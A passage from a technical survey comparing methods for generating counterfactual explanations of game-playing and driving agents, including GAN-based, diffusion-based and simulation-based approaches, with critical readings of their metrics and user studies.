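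None of the three measures captures whether the image makes sense. Saulières reprints a Pac-Man example in which the agent moves right and the target action is to move left. Pac-Man is missing from CSE's image, while GANterfactual-RL's shows her partly visible in the left half of the maze. Leaving her out barely worsens the proximity and sparsity scores.

The differences in speed matter less than they appear to in the table, because only CSE's slowest case, the normal Space Invaders agent, would be tedious in an interactive tool. The times also exclude training the networks.

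### A motionless game and an imitated agent

The validity figures for GANterfactual-RL come from the motionless test described earlier, in which Huber and colleagues copy the single generated frame four times. They recorded only the latest frame because it usually influences the decision most. They do not report a simple control that would show how much the copying distorts the result, which is to copy a real frame four times and count how often the agent still takes its original action. If it did so only 80% of the time, a validity of 0.70 would be fairly good.

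The missing frames also affect training. Suppose a ghost is two squares from Pac-Man, approaching in one game and retreating in another. The latest frames may be identical, yet the agent may flee in the first case and carry on in the second. $D_{cls}$ then receives the same picture with two different labels, so it can at best learn how often each label occurs. The generator gets no signal about motion, so it cannot show that the agent would have acted differently if the ghost had been moving away.

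Even with full information, $D_{cls}$ would only imitate the agent. It is trained on recorded screens but applied to generated ones, which may look slightly different. The generator can reduce its loss with an image that $D_{cls}$ assigns to the target action but that doesn't change the agent's action. The published results don't separate these cases from those in which even $D_{cls}$ didn't assign the image to the target action, so it is unclear how much a better imitation would help.

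### SAFE-RL and a reversed ranking

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024), the third GAN-based method in Saulières's survey, addresses both problems. It generates all four greyscale frames, plus a colour version of the latest one for the viewer. It also replaces the imitation with the agent itself, so the generator minimises $-\log \pi(a' \mid s')$ directly. The generator receives a saliency map of the query state, and a further loss penalises changes outside the regions the map marks as important. The generator can also copy pixels from the original wherever it makes no change, which keeps the background clean.

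SAFE-RL is less independent of the agent's inner workings than GANterfactual-RL, because computing its saliency maps requires the network's weights. Errors in those maps can also affect the explanations. If a map misses something the agent relies on, the loss penalizes the generator for changing it, so the explanation may hide the dependence a tester is looking for.

Samadi and colleagues compared SAFE-RL with both earlier methods in two driving simulations and three Atari games. For each simulation or game, they trained three agents with different learning algorithms. The table gives the lowest and highest validity among the three agents, as percentages.

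| Environment | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 81–100 | 74–78 | 99–100 |
| Roundabout | did not converge | 28–82 | 60–100 |
| Pong | 71–96 | 66–85 | 94–100 |
| Space Invaders | 71–100 | 30–35 | 46–57 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 76–100 | 25–41 | 39–43 |

CSE clearly lost in the comparison by Huber and colleagues, but in the one by Samadi and colleagues it beats GANterfactual-RL for 11 of the 12 agents on which it could be trained. It even beats SAFE-RL in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Samadi and colleagues attribute its success in those two games to overfitting, because the images kept repeating the same scenes. The reconstruction loss in GANterfactual-RL is meant to prevent such repetition. A method that showed one suitable real screen for each action, whatever the query state, could reach 100% validity and look perfectly realistic without explaining anything.

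The other measures support this reading. Validity means little unless the image also stays close to the query state, so it is better to change a smaller share of the pixels. Samadi and colleagues report that, for one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents, CSE changed 90% of pixels, GANterfactual-RL 74% and SAFE-RL 56%. The average size of the change was nearly ten times as large for CSE as for SAFE-RL.

Overfitting in two games doesn't explain why CSE also did well in Pong and on the highway, but tuning may be part of the answer. Huber and colleagues reused the published settings and changed only the size of the latent representation for Pac-Man, while Samadi and colleagues searched for the best sizes of three of its latent spaces. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores in the first comparison, since Matthew Olson, the lead author of the CSE papers, is also an author of GANterfactual-RL.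 In the second comparison, Samadi and colleagues write that CSE's user cannot choose the target action, although CSE as published searches for a state in which the agent would take that action. If they ran it without a target and counted any change of action as a success, CSE had an easier test than the others, but their paper defines validity by the target action.

In each paper, the team's own method performs better overall. The two comparisons also use different agents, so neither establishes whether CSE or GANterfactual-RL ranks higher on validity. In both comparisons, though, GANterfactual-RL usually changes less of the image than CSE does.

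An ablation in *SAFE-RL* suggests that the two problems it set out to repair, motion and imitation, may have mattered less than one might expect, at least for one highway agent. Samadi and colleagues switched off both losses that involve saliency. Without them, the model still generated four frames and trained against the real agent, but its validity was 77%, barely above the 74% of GANterfactual-RL. Training the generator to predict the saliency map of its own output raised validity to 95%, and using both losses raised it to 100%.

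SAFE-RL reports only marginal gains on the usual measures of how real an image looks. Its claim that sparser images would help people more is an inference from earlier user studies, because the paper includes none of its own. Training directly against the agent also makes adversarial examples a concern again.

### Translation without pixels, and edits without a target

Gajcin and colleagues tested the translation idea on their bike-sharing simulation, where the state is a list of 38 numbers rather than an image. They accepted any change of action, which made the task easier than reaching a given target action. Their version of GANterfactual-RL took about 16 hours to train and then generated each state in under a millisecond. Only 82% of these states were plausible, meaning that no station held more bikes, lent more bikes or had a larger shortage than its capacity. On average, the generated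 state differed from the original in about 69% of the features. Three methods that search through the simulator took 35 to 191 seconds per state, but all their states were plausible and they changed between 31% and 59% of the features. Some of the faults in GANterfactual-RL's game images may therefore come from translation itself, which learns what states tend to look like without learning the rules behind them.

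No image generator since SAFE-RL appears to have been compared with both CSE and GANterfactual-RL in a published study. Recent work on driving starts with the edit instead. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) erases a pedestrian from real camera images, fills the gap with plausible background and measures how the planned path changes. It tests six driving policies this way. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. With the pedestrian visible, the policies clearly steered or slowed to keep their distance in only 15 of those cases.

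Yang and colleagues also ran checks that the Atari comparisons lack. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones. When they pasted the same kind of filler onto empty road, the plans moved 5% to 17% as much as when they removed a pedestrian, which suggests roughly how much of the response comes from the editing itself.

Starting from an edit removes the need for a target action, but someone still has to choose what to change, as in the tests by Atrey and colleagues. Two other papers on driving partly automate this choice. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that the driving model's output gives as the reason for its plan, then reruns the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model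 to select an edit from a fixed list and a diffusion-based image editor to draw it, then reruns the planner with all other inputs unchanged.

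## Why realistic counterfactual states are hard to produce

The simplest way to get a realistic counterfactual state would be to search recordings of the agent's past games for screens where it took the counterfactual action, and pick the one most like the query state. Olson and colleagues built such a search as a baseline, and every image it returned was a real game screen. But even 25 million recorded frames often contained nothing close to the query state. Some results had an extra alien on the far side of the screen, and others came from after the game had reset.

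Editing existing screens doesn't help much either. In their 2019 paper, Olson and colleagues discuss methods for photographs that swap regions between two images or fill in an erased region. On Atari screens the results look unrealistic, because such edits easily break the rules of the game. A generator therefore has to produce a screen that never occurred, and many of the problems come from how it learns to do this.

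### Changes too small to see

A search that ignores realism can change the agent's action without changing anything a person would notice. The Space Invaders agent takes in 25,600 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each number changes by 0.01, and each change raises the raw score of one action by 0.0001. Together the changes raise that score by 2.56, which makes the action about 13 times as likely as another that was equally likely before.

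The fast gradient sign method makes such a change in a single step. Aimed at a chosen action $a'$, it computes

$$s' = s - \eta \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_s L(s, a')\bigr), \qquad L(s,a') = -\log \pi(a' \mid s).$$

The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to make $a'$ more probable, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to show how a search for a counterfactual image can turn into an adversarial attack. The agent chooses the target action for the resulting image, which stays very close to the original. But every pixel with a nonzero gradient has changed by the same tiny amount, so the difference between the two images doesn't single out any object.

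The Contrastive Explanation Method, which returned images that were either unchanged or full of "snow", also searches among pixels. Olson and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and ran the method on the small grey frames that the agent receives.

Both failures probably occur because nothing in a search over separate pixels makes neighbouring pixels change together to form an alien or a shot. The search leaves the image unchanged when the penalty on changes is heavy, and can alter whichever scattered pixels influence the agent most when it is lighter. Olson and colleagues considered the results too poor even for a baseline in their study of realism, so they used an ablated version of their own model instead.

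CSE is much less prone to this problem because its generator draws the whole screen from 22 numbers and cannot place specks wherever they would influence the agent. But it also has to draw every part of the screen correctly.

### Codes that match no screen

An autoencoder is trained only on the codes of real screens, which does little to constrain how it decodes the codes in between, the "holes" mentioned earlier. A counterfactual search is likely to end up in one of these holes because it is designed to move away from the query state's code.

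In ablations by Olson and colleagues, a generator that drew images from the agent's latent representation $z$ alone restored the original screens accurately, which surprised them, but its counterfactual states were quite unrealistic. So $z$ contained enough information to draw a screen, but the images became unrealistic when the search moved $z$ to a value that the agent had not produced. Giving the generator the action distribution as well did not solve the problem.

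Another ablation, which gave the generator CSE's scene code and the Wasserstein code but not the action distribution, failed in the opposite way. The images were of high quality, but the counterfactual states typically showed no change. Presumably the generator could draw the screen from the scene code and had little use for the Wasserstein code. An unchanged screen would score well in any test of realism, but it explains nothing.

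Olson and colleagues also checked that the Wasserstein autoencoder preserved what the agent needs. They passed each $z$ through the autoencoder, let the agent act on the result, and found that its average score stayed the same. This is better evidence for states that occur in play than for the points where a counterfactual search stops, because the agent may not have visited those points.

### Missing shots and doubled submarines

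CSE's generator learns by reducing the squared error over all pixels, so an object's weight in training depends on its size, not its importance in the game. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, and a shot might cover 8 of them. With squared error, each pixel contributes a gradient of twice its error. If the generator leaves out a white shot on a black background and draws every other pixel wrong by 2 steps out of 255, then with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the missing shot contributes 8 × 2 × 1 = 16, while the background contributes about 33,600 × 2 × 2/255, or 527. Most of the training signal therefore goes towards correcting background errors too small to see.

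Olson and colleagues counter this with loss clipping, which they took from earlier work on learned models of Atari games. If $\hat{s}_i$ is the generated value of a pixel and $s_i$ the real one, the loss for that pixel becomes

$$\ell_i = \max\bigl((\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2,\; C\bigr), \qquad C = 0.0001.$$

Any error below 0.01, or about 2 steps out of 255, now gives the same loss as no error. The slope of the loss is zero in that range, so pixels with such small errors stop influencing training. In the example, this removes the background's 527 and leaves the shot's 16. Olson and colleagues call the clipping critical for keeping small objects such as shots.

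Clipping is only a partial remedy, because background pixels with slightly larger errors still compete with the shot. It also can't restore a shot when the generator lacks information about the shot's position. In the 2019 paper, Olson and colleagues list disappearing shots as one of the more noticeable faults. Two years later, they used clipping and shots still vanished occasionally. They warn that this could matter more in a game like Pong, where the small object is the ball.

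Squared error also affects how the generator draws an object when its inputs leave the position open. Suppose a pixel is bright with probability $q$ and dark otherwise. The brightness $v$ with the lowest expected error is

$$\arg\min_v \; q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = q.$$

If a shot is equally likely to be in any of 20 places, the best image under this loss shows it at 5% brightness in each, so it practically vanishes. If a submarine is equally likely to be in either of two places, the best image shows two half-bright submarines.

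This probably explains a strange picture from Seaquest, a game in which the agent steers a submarine, shoots at enemies and rescues divers. One of CSE's counterfactual states contains two submarines, although no training screen did. Olson and colleagues describe this as the generator's best prediction from the inputs it received. Those inputs come from different situations, and if they imply different positions for the submarine, training on squared error would favor drawing both.

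Ms. Pac-Man may be missing from CSE's image in the earlier example for the same reason, since she is small and her position in the maze is closely related to the action. But she would also be missing if the scene code did not include her.

CSE's discriminator receives only the scene code, so no part of CSE's training directly checks whether a counterfactual screen looks real. A discriminator that inspected the finished image could learn to reject screens with no player or with two players. GANterfactual-RL includes such a check, but its Pac-Man was still only partly visible.

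Olson and colleagues found most artefacts minor, such as slight blurring, and did not think they seriously hindered participants. Obvious faults may do less harm than subtle ones. Anyone who has played Seaquest will distrust a picture with two submarines, but a Space Invaders screen without a shot looks normal. If the generator dropped the shot by accident, the highlights would still mark where it had been, and the viewer might conclude that the agent had been reacting to it.

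### How much the picture changes

The weight $\lambda$ in CSE's training also affects how different the counterfactual state looks from the original. Olson and colleagues illustrate this with a single frame in which the agent moves left and fires, and the counterfactual action is to fire without moving. They trained several models with different values of $\lambda$ and generated the counterfactual state with each. At low values the changes are almost imperceptible. They grow as $\lambda$ rises, and at high values the screen is distorted.

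The agent and the question are the same in every picture, so the size of the change doesn't measure how different the situation would have to be for the agent to choose another action. Olson and colleagues chose the higher $\lambda$ for the flawed Space Invaders agent to make the changes visible.

They did not automate the choice of $\lambda$, but they think a non-expert could find a suitable value by looking at the images, because a fairly wide range of values gives good images. In support, they say participants in their realism study clearly recognised images spoiled by a $\lambda$ that was too high. But that study used only one version of CSE, which it compared with real screens and an ablated model that has no $\lambda$. Looking at the images can also only rule out values that are too high. When $\lambda$ is too low, the screens still look fine, so the person choosing would have to know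 how much should change to spot the problem.

### The realism study

Olson and colleagues asked 30 people who were not machine learning experts to judge how real the images looked. About half were undergraduates and the rest were from the local community. Twenty were men and ten were women, and 80% were between 18 and 30. Each participant played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 screens in random order. Ten screens came from the game, ten from CSE, and ten from the ablated model, which draws directly from $z$.

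The scale ran from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"), with 2 meaning "most parts fake", 3 "more than half fake", 4 "more than half real" and 5 "most parts real". The average ratings were 1.93 for the ablated model, 4.00 for CSE and 4.97 for the real game, so CSE covered about two thirds of the distance from the ablated model to the real game. Even the real screens averaged about one point below the maximum, perhaps because people who expect fakes start to doubt genuine images.

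The difference between CSE and the real game was not statistically significant (one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.458). This test ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. If the two kinds of image did not differ systematically, a result at least this far in the tested direction would occur about 46% of the time.

So the test doesn't show that the real screens looked better, but it doesn't show that the two looked equally good either. A small study can easily miss a real difference, and the best estimate is still a gap of 0.97 points, almost one full step on the scale. To show that the two were equally good, the researchers would have had to choose a tolerance beforehand, say half a point, and show that the data exclude any larger difference. The average gap already exceeds half a point. Olson and colleagues are fairly careful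 here, describing their images as close to the real game on average but imperfect.

The p-value is also hard to reconcile with the averages. A value so near 0.5 means that the ranks on the two sides almost balanced. With an average gap of nearly a point, that would require an unusual pattern of ratings, such as a few large differences in favour of the real screens and many small ones in favour of CSE. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 paper reports the spread of the ratings or whether the test paired participants or images.

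Both papers seem to describe the same study. In 2019, Olson and colleagues reported the same number of participants, mix of images, three averages and p-value. The two reports should therefore count as one result from one sample. The 2021 paper mentions an early version of the work but doesn't say that the ratings come from it. The participants probably rated images from the 2019 model, which had a lower $\lambda$ than later models. If so, nobody measured the realism of the images in the later flawed-agent experiment.

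Ratings of individual screens also can't reveal every artefact. A screen that has lost a shot may still deserve a 6, and the loss only matters when the screen appears next to the query state.

### Diffusion models as a filter

Researchers who explain image classifiers have largely moved from GANs to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, one mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

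$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, so that later steps are noisier. A network learns to undo the noise one step at a time. If it starts from pure noise, it produces a new image. If it starts from a moderately noisy photograph, it produces something similar to the original, with the fine detail drawn afresh.

Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE) (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses this to turn an adversarial attack into an explanation. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) describes the procedure. Suppose a classifier labels a face as "not smiling" and the target label is "smiling".

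1. ACE starts with a copy $x'$ of the photograph, adds noise up to a chosen depth $\tau$, and lets the diffusion model remove it again. The cleaned image is $F_\tau(x')$.
2. The classifier evaluates the cleaned image, and ACE computes how each pixel of $x'$ should change to make "smiling" more likely. This amounts to reducing the loss $L(F_\tau(x'), \text{smiling})$.
3. ACE changes $x'$ slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Ha and Bender call the result the pre-explanation.
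4. ACE keeps only the areas with the largest changes and restores the original photograph everywhere else. The diffusion model then redraws the transitions so that no seams remain.

The filter is meant to block the invisible perturbations described above. The added noise tends to hide a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, and the diffusion model is unlikely to restore it, but a raised corner of the mouth is large enough to survive. Since the classifier receives the image only after filtering, the search gains little from changes that the filter removes.

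Later methods have improved on ACE's realism and speed. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, keep the image at one moderate noise level while editing it and stop once the classifier gives the target a probability of 85%. They measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. For adding or removing smiles on small face images, they report an FID of 0.69 for FiRe, 1.27 for the better version of ACE and 3.17 for DiME, an earlier diffusion method. Two older methods without diffusion models scored 10.2 and 29.4.

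However, copying most of a photograph unchanged also lowers the FID. The gap is smaller on a variant of the metric that gives unchanged regions less influence, with 3.14 for FiRe, 3.97 for ACE and 4.89 for DiME. FiRe produced 1,000 images in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each.

The noise level in FiRe requires a compromise similar to that for $\lambda$ in CSE. On larger face images, a level of 0.2 changed the classifier's decision in 87.3% of cases. A level of 0.4 raised this to 99.9%, with an FID of 1.98. At 0.8 the success rate was the same, but the FID rose to 12.6.

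### Realistic images can still mislead

A classifier's quirks can affect even images that look entirely real. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested for this by training a second classifier, from a different random starting point, to imitate the first. An image that exploits an accident of the first classifier's weights is unlikely to have the same effect on the second. Their method, SCE, searches with a smoothed imitation of the classifier to reduce the influence of small local quirks.

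The test used an ordinary smile classifier and one trained with a misleading clue, a copyright tag that appeared mostly with one of the two answers. In the table, "changed" is the share of images that changed the classifier's decision, and "held up" is the share of those images that also changed the imitation's decision.

| Method | Ordinary: changed | Ordinary: held up | With tag: changed | With tag: held up |
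|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

With the ordinary classifier, most of the changes also work on the imitation. With the copyright tag, DiME succeeds in 88.5% of cases by the usual measure, but only about 11% of all its attempts also work on the imitation. This matters for finding flawed agents because a classifier that relies on a tag is flawed in much the same way. The test may favour SCE, which also searches with an imitation of the classifier, and a change can fail because the imitation is poor. Still, the differences are large. Zeng and colleagues report FiRe's success rate only on the original classifier, and a high rate there doesn't rule out changes that would fail on an imitation.

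Bender and colleagues conclude that an ugly image that reveals the right feature is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. Similarly, CSE's realism score of 4.00 measures how the screen looks, not whether the change in it reflects what the agent uses.

### What an agent would require

To use a method like ACE on a game-playing agent, researchers would first need to train a diffusion model of the game's screens on recorded play. Zeng and colleagues trained one model for each set of images, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four graphics processors, and used it with existing classifiers. One model per game might similarly serve several agents, provided the recordings cover the situations that all of them encounter. CSE and GANterfactual-RL need new networks for each agent, so a difference between two agents' counterfactual states can come from the generators rather than from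 the agents themselves. This would be less likely with a shared diffusion model.

Small objects would still be at risk, because a filter that removes faint patterns might also remove a shot. ACE's last step would help preserve shots far from the edit by restoring the original pixels there, whereas CSE redraws the whole image.

The four frames the agent receives must also be consistent with each other. If the counterfactual state removes an alien from the latest frame, it must also be missing from the three earlier frames. If a shot moves, its path must match the speed of shots in the game. Filtering each frame separately would not ensure this. A diffusion model could treat the four frames as layers of one image and learn how they fit together, much as SAFE-RL already generates all four with a GAN.

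Finally, the search has to use the agent to find which changes make the target action more likely. For this, ACE needs gradients through the policy and the whole denoising process. It also has to give the policy clean images, because networks trained on clean images are unreliable on noisy ones, as Oueslati and colleagues point out for classifiers. Cleaning the images can take a lot of computation. DiME does it at every step of its search and needs around 1,800 steps for one counterfactual image.

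A tester who can only run the agent would need something closer to the method in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026). It encodes each image with a fixed, general-purpose vision model and fits a simple linear rule that predicts the classifier's output from the code. It then moves the code across the decision boundary and uses a diffusion model to draw the result. For a hair-colour classifier, this produced about 12 images per second, while SCE took roughly 50 seconds per image. But only 42% of the attempts both changed the classifier's decision and held up on an imitation of the classifier, compared with 92% for SCE. A general-purpose vision model may also fail to register a shot of a few pixels, and then no change to the image's code could reveal that the agent reacts to shots.

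Saulières's survey, which stops at 2024, covers five methods that explain an action with counterfactual states, and none of them uses a diffusion model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* does apply a diffusion-based image editor to a policy's input, but it starts from a chosen edit, whereas a counterfactual search would have to find an edit that leads the policy to the desired action.

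## Counterfactual trajectories and states obtained by simulation

A counterfactual state can look real even if the agent could never have reached it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has crashed into another vehicle. One counterfactual state puts the car in the lane to its left and another puts it in the lane to its right. Both look realistic, and the car avoids the crash in both. But a third vehicle was blocking the left lane just before the crash, so the car could only have moved to the right. Neither state shows this, because neither includes the moments before the crash.

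Running the environment itself solves this problem. Simulating the agent's available actions produces only reachable states, and the game draws them, so no shots go missing. This approach requires a simulator that one can pause, restore and rerun, whereas GANterfactual-RL needs only recordings.

Testers also sometimes need states that can't be reached from the query state. For example, Elashkin and Grumberg tested their taxi by changing the passenger's destination. No action of the taxi does this, so a simulation starting from the query state could never produce the test.

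Researchers have used simulation to study three questions: what would have changed the agent's action, what the agent would do from an unfamiliar state, and what would have happened if it had acted differently. Answering one may not help much with the others. For example, if a video shows that changing lanes would have caused a crash, staying in lane was a good choice, but the agent may have stayed there without registering the other car.

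### Starting the agent somewhere unfamiliar

An agent can earn a high score from its usual starting point and fail from everywhere else. Recordings of normal play won't reveal this if the agent takes nearly the same route every time. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore use a second policy to take the agent off its route. Their procedure has four steps:

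1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let the exploring policy take control for a fixed number of steps and move to a place the agent rarely visits.
3. Hand control back to the agent and let it play to the end.
4. Show the viewer a video of what the agent does from that point on.

The exploring policy reaches states through ordinary moves, so the agent could get to all of them. Placing the agent directly in a random position doesn't ensure this, because in many environments it is hard to exclude unreachable positions. Frost and colleagues call the states the policy reaches counterfactual states, although they are not minimal changes of a query state and the agent need not act differently in them.

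The reason this should help follows from the probability of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

If neither the policy $\pi$ nor the environment's rules $P$ change after training, only the distribution of starting states, $p_0$, can make the agent's behaviour look different in use. Videos that begin from the same mix of states as in use would then show the behaviour to expect. Nobody knows that mix in advance, so Frost and colleagues aim for an even spread over all reachable states. For their experiment they programmed an exploring policy that picks a reachable cell at random and walks to it, so the results don't show how well a learned exploring policy would do.

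The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. Participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk each watched ten videos of one kind: random runs from the usual starting room, runs containing the moments at which the agent was most certain of its action, or counterfactual trajectories. They then did two tasks. In one, they saw the agent in a room from which it usually failed and had to pick its actual continuation from three videos. One of the wrong videos came from a policy that always succeeded, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In the other task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given start.

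| Videos | Correct continuation | Success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% (10 people) | 63.2% (19 people) |
| Most certain moments | 14.6% (10 people) | 64.1% (17 people) |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36.4% (10 people) | 69.0% (21 people) |

The people who saw only the usual room did far worse than guessing on the first task. They had watched the agent succeed from there and presumably expected it to succeed again. Counterfactual trajectories removed this false impression, and the people who saw them did better by a statistically significant margin. But they scored only about three percentage points above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

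The kind of video made no significant difference to how well participants predicted success. Frost and colleagues used two agents for this task, and each could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "failure" would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups. The researchers noticed informally that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. A tester who assumes this will overlook the failures that the videos are meant to reveal.

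The method also cannot cover every difference between training and use. It doesn't help if the agent starts in a state it could not have reached during training, or if the rules change everywhere, so that the same actions have different effects. Frost and colleagues expect it to work if, say, someone removes a piece of wall and the agent's internal representation barely changes, or if the rules change in only a few places. The videos cannot predict such a rule change, but they can show what the agent does once the change has taken it somewhere new. The study varied only the starting position.

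### Drawing the state the agent should have been in

An exploring policy can show how the agent reacts to a missing object only if some action removes that object. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes a method for explaining failures of this sort. The method builds on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. The world model encodes the current image and the history as a latent representation, predicts how an action will change it, and can decode the result into an image. In effect, it estimates the transition function, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

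A reverse world model estimates $P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, the probability of each previous state given the present one and the action that led to it. To train it, the researchers reverse stretches of recorded experience and leave out the rewards. They also shift the actions by one place, so that each image is paired with the action that produced it. The network then learns to predict the earlier image from the later one.

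Suppose the agent walks past a stove that the user wanted it to use. The forward model predicts what would follow from using the stove. The reverse model uses this prediction to infer an earlier state the agent should have been in for that action to make sense, and the decoder draws that state.

One might expect the backward step to undo the forward step and return the original state. By Bayes' rule, though, an exact reverse model would satisfy

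$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_t),$$

where $P(s_t)$ is how common the state was in training. The last two factors favour familiar states in which the agent tended to take the action. If the stove always stood in one corner during training, the model will tend to draw it there even after somebody has moved it. The procedure does not feed the drawn state back to the policy to check that it would choose the action, so it has the same gap as CSE.

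The researchers tested the images on 70 people, 33 in a control group and 37 in a treatment group. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, in a game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. The recipes called for ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense to find the answer. In each of four scenarios, someone had tampered with the environment, and participants had to work out how. Both groups saw the video and four snapshots, one of them from the moment the agent left the best route. The treatment group also saw the state that the reverse model had generated for each snapshot, displayed next to it. Participants answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

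| What had happened | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Essential object moved | 33.3% | 86.5% |
| Essential object obstructed | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Essential object removed | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| All scenarios | 26.5% | 64.9% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The treatment group also reported higher satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004) and trust (p ≈ 0.03), and reported less mental effort on a standard workload questionnaire (p ≈ 0.0001). They spent about as long on each scenario as the control group (3.55 minutes versus 3.68).

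These are large effects, but the participants were looking for a fault in the environment. The researchers had deliberately overfit the agents, training each in a fixed layout where objects never moved or disappeared, so that any tampering would disrupt its behaviour. Someone testing a flawed agent has the opposite problem, since the fault lies in the agent and the environment is normal. The scenario with the non-essential object is the closest to this, because the agent's behaviour depended on something it didn't need for the recipe. Even with the generated images, only 10 of 37 people identified the cause in that scenario.

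A picture of the original layout would have been a stronger control. Each agent had learned only one layout, so the picture might have exposed the tampering just as well as the reverse model did. The higher trust ratings are also hard to interpret. The questions were about "the tool", which could mean the explanation or the agent, and every agent that participants saw had just performed badly.

### Searching for states within reach

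A simulator makes it possible to search for a counterfactual state by trying out actions. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) build a tree from the query state $s$, where each branch is an action and each node is the state it leads to. The search extends the tree 300 times, exploring both promising branches and less explored ones. It then returns the best state it found in which the agent would take the counterfactual action $a'$.

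"Best" means the lowest value of a loss that scores the sequence of actions $\sigma = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ leading to the state:

$$L(s, \sigma, a') = \alpha R + \beta\Bigl(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr) + \gamma\Bigl(1 - \frac{N_{a'}}{N}\Bigr).$$

$R$ is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $p_i$ is the probability that the agent chooses the $i$-th action, so the second term penalises paths the agent is unlikely to take. Gajcin and Dusparic call this property fidelity, a word Olson and colleagues use for realism. Chance events may alter the outcome, so for the last term the search replays the sequence $N = 10$ times and counts how often the agent ends up choosing $a'$.

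The second term prevents misleading answers. Suppose an agent needs either a red or a blue key to open a door, and prefers the blue one. It is true that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key, but a viewer told this might conclude that it prefers red keys. The term also favours short paths, because the product of the action probabilities shrinks with every uncertain step. Three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36, which gives a penalty of 0.64.

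RACCER's answers therefore tend to come from the agent's near future. They are representative of normal play, but they will probably not reveal a flaw that appears only in states the agent rarely visits. The search also cannot change one thing and leave everything else the same. In Space Invaders, it could remove an alien only by letting the game run until the agent shot it, and by then the other aliens would have moved.

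Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a partly icy grid, every state from GANterfactual-RL was realistic under the rules. But these states had an average reachability score of 1.0, the worst possible, compared with 0.15 for RACCER. A state scored 1.0 if it did not appear in a search tree of up to 20 actions, so a longer path might still have led to some of these states. RACCER's validity was 1.0, compared with 0.46 for GANterfactual-RL, but the filter guarantees a validity of 1.0 for every state RACCER returns.

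RACCER found no counterfactual state in about a fifth of the Frozen Lake cases. In 72 of those 77 cases, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action in such a setting. With an agent trained for a tenth of the time, RACCER found a counterfactual state in 43.5% of cases, and the validity of GANterfactual-RL fell to 0.20.

The user study used the other environment, a 5 by 5 grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon along a row or column clear of trees and walls. Participants saw two agents, one that took longer routes to keep penalties low and one that chopped through walls to finish sooner. After attention checks, 58 people who saw explanations from GANterfactual-RL and 63 who saw explanations from RACCER remained. For each agent, they studied ten states with two counterfactual states each, then predicted its action in ten new states without help.

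RACCER's group predicted 76.2% of the actions correctly and GANterfactual-RL's group 70.9% (one-tailed p = 0.0185), a difference of about one prediction in 20. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped. The researchers also removed unrealistic examples beforehand, so participants didn't see GANterfactual-RL's worst ones.

Participants then had to say which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. RACCER's group was right 53.2% of the time and the other group 58.6%, which is not a significant difference, and both were little better than chance. Participants could predict an agent's next move without knowing how it differed from another agent, and that difference is closer to what a tester looking for a flaw needs to know. Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not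 significantly more actionable, even though the method was designed to give reachable advice.

### Comparing the outcomes of two actions

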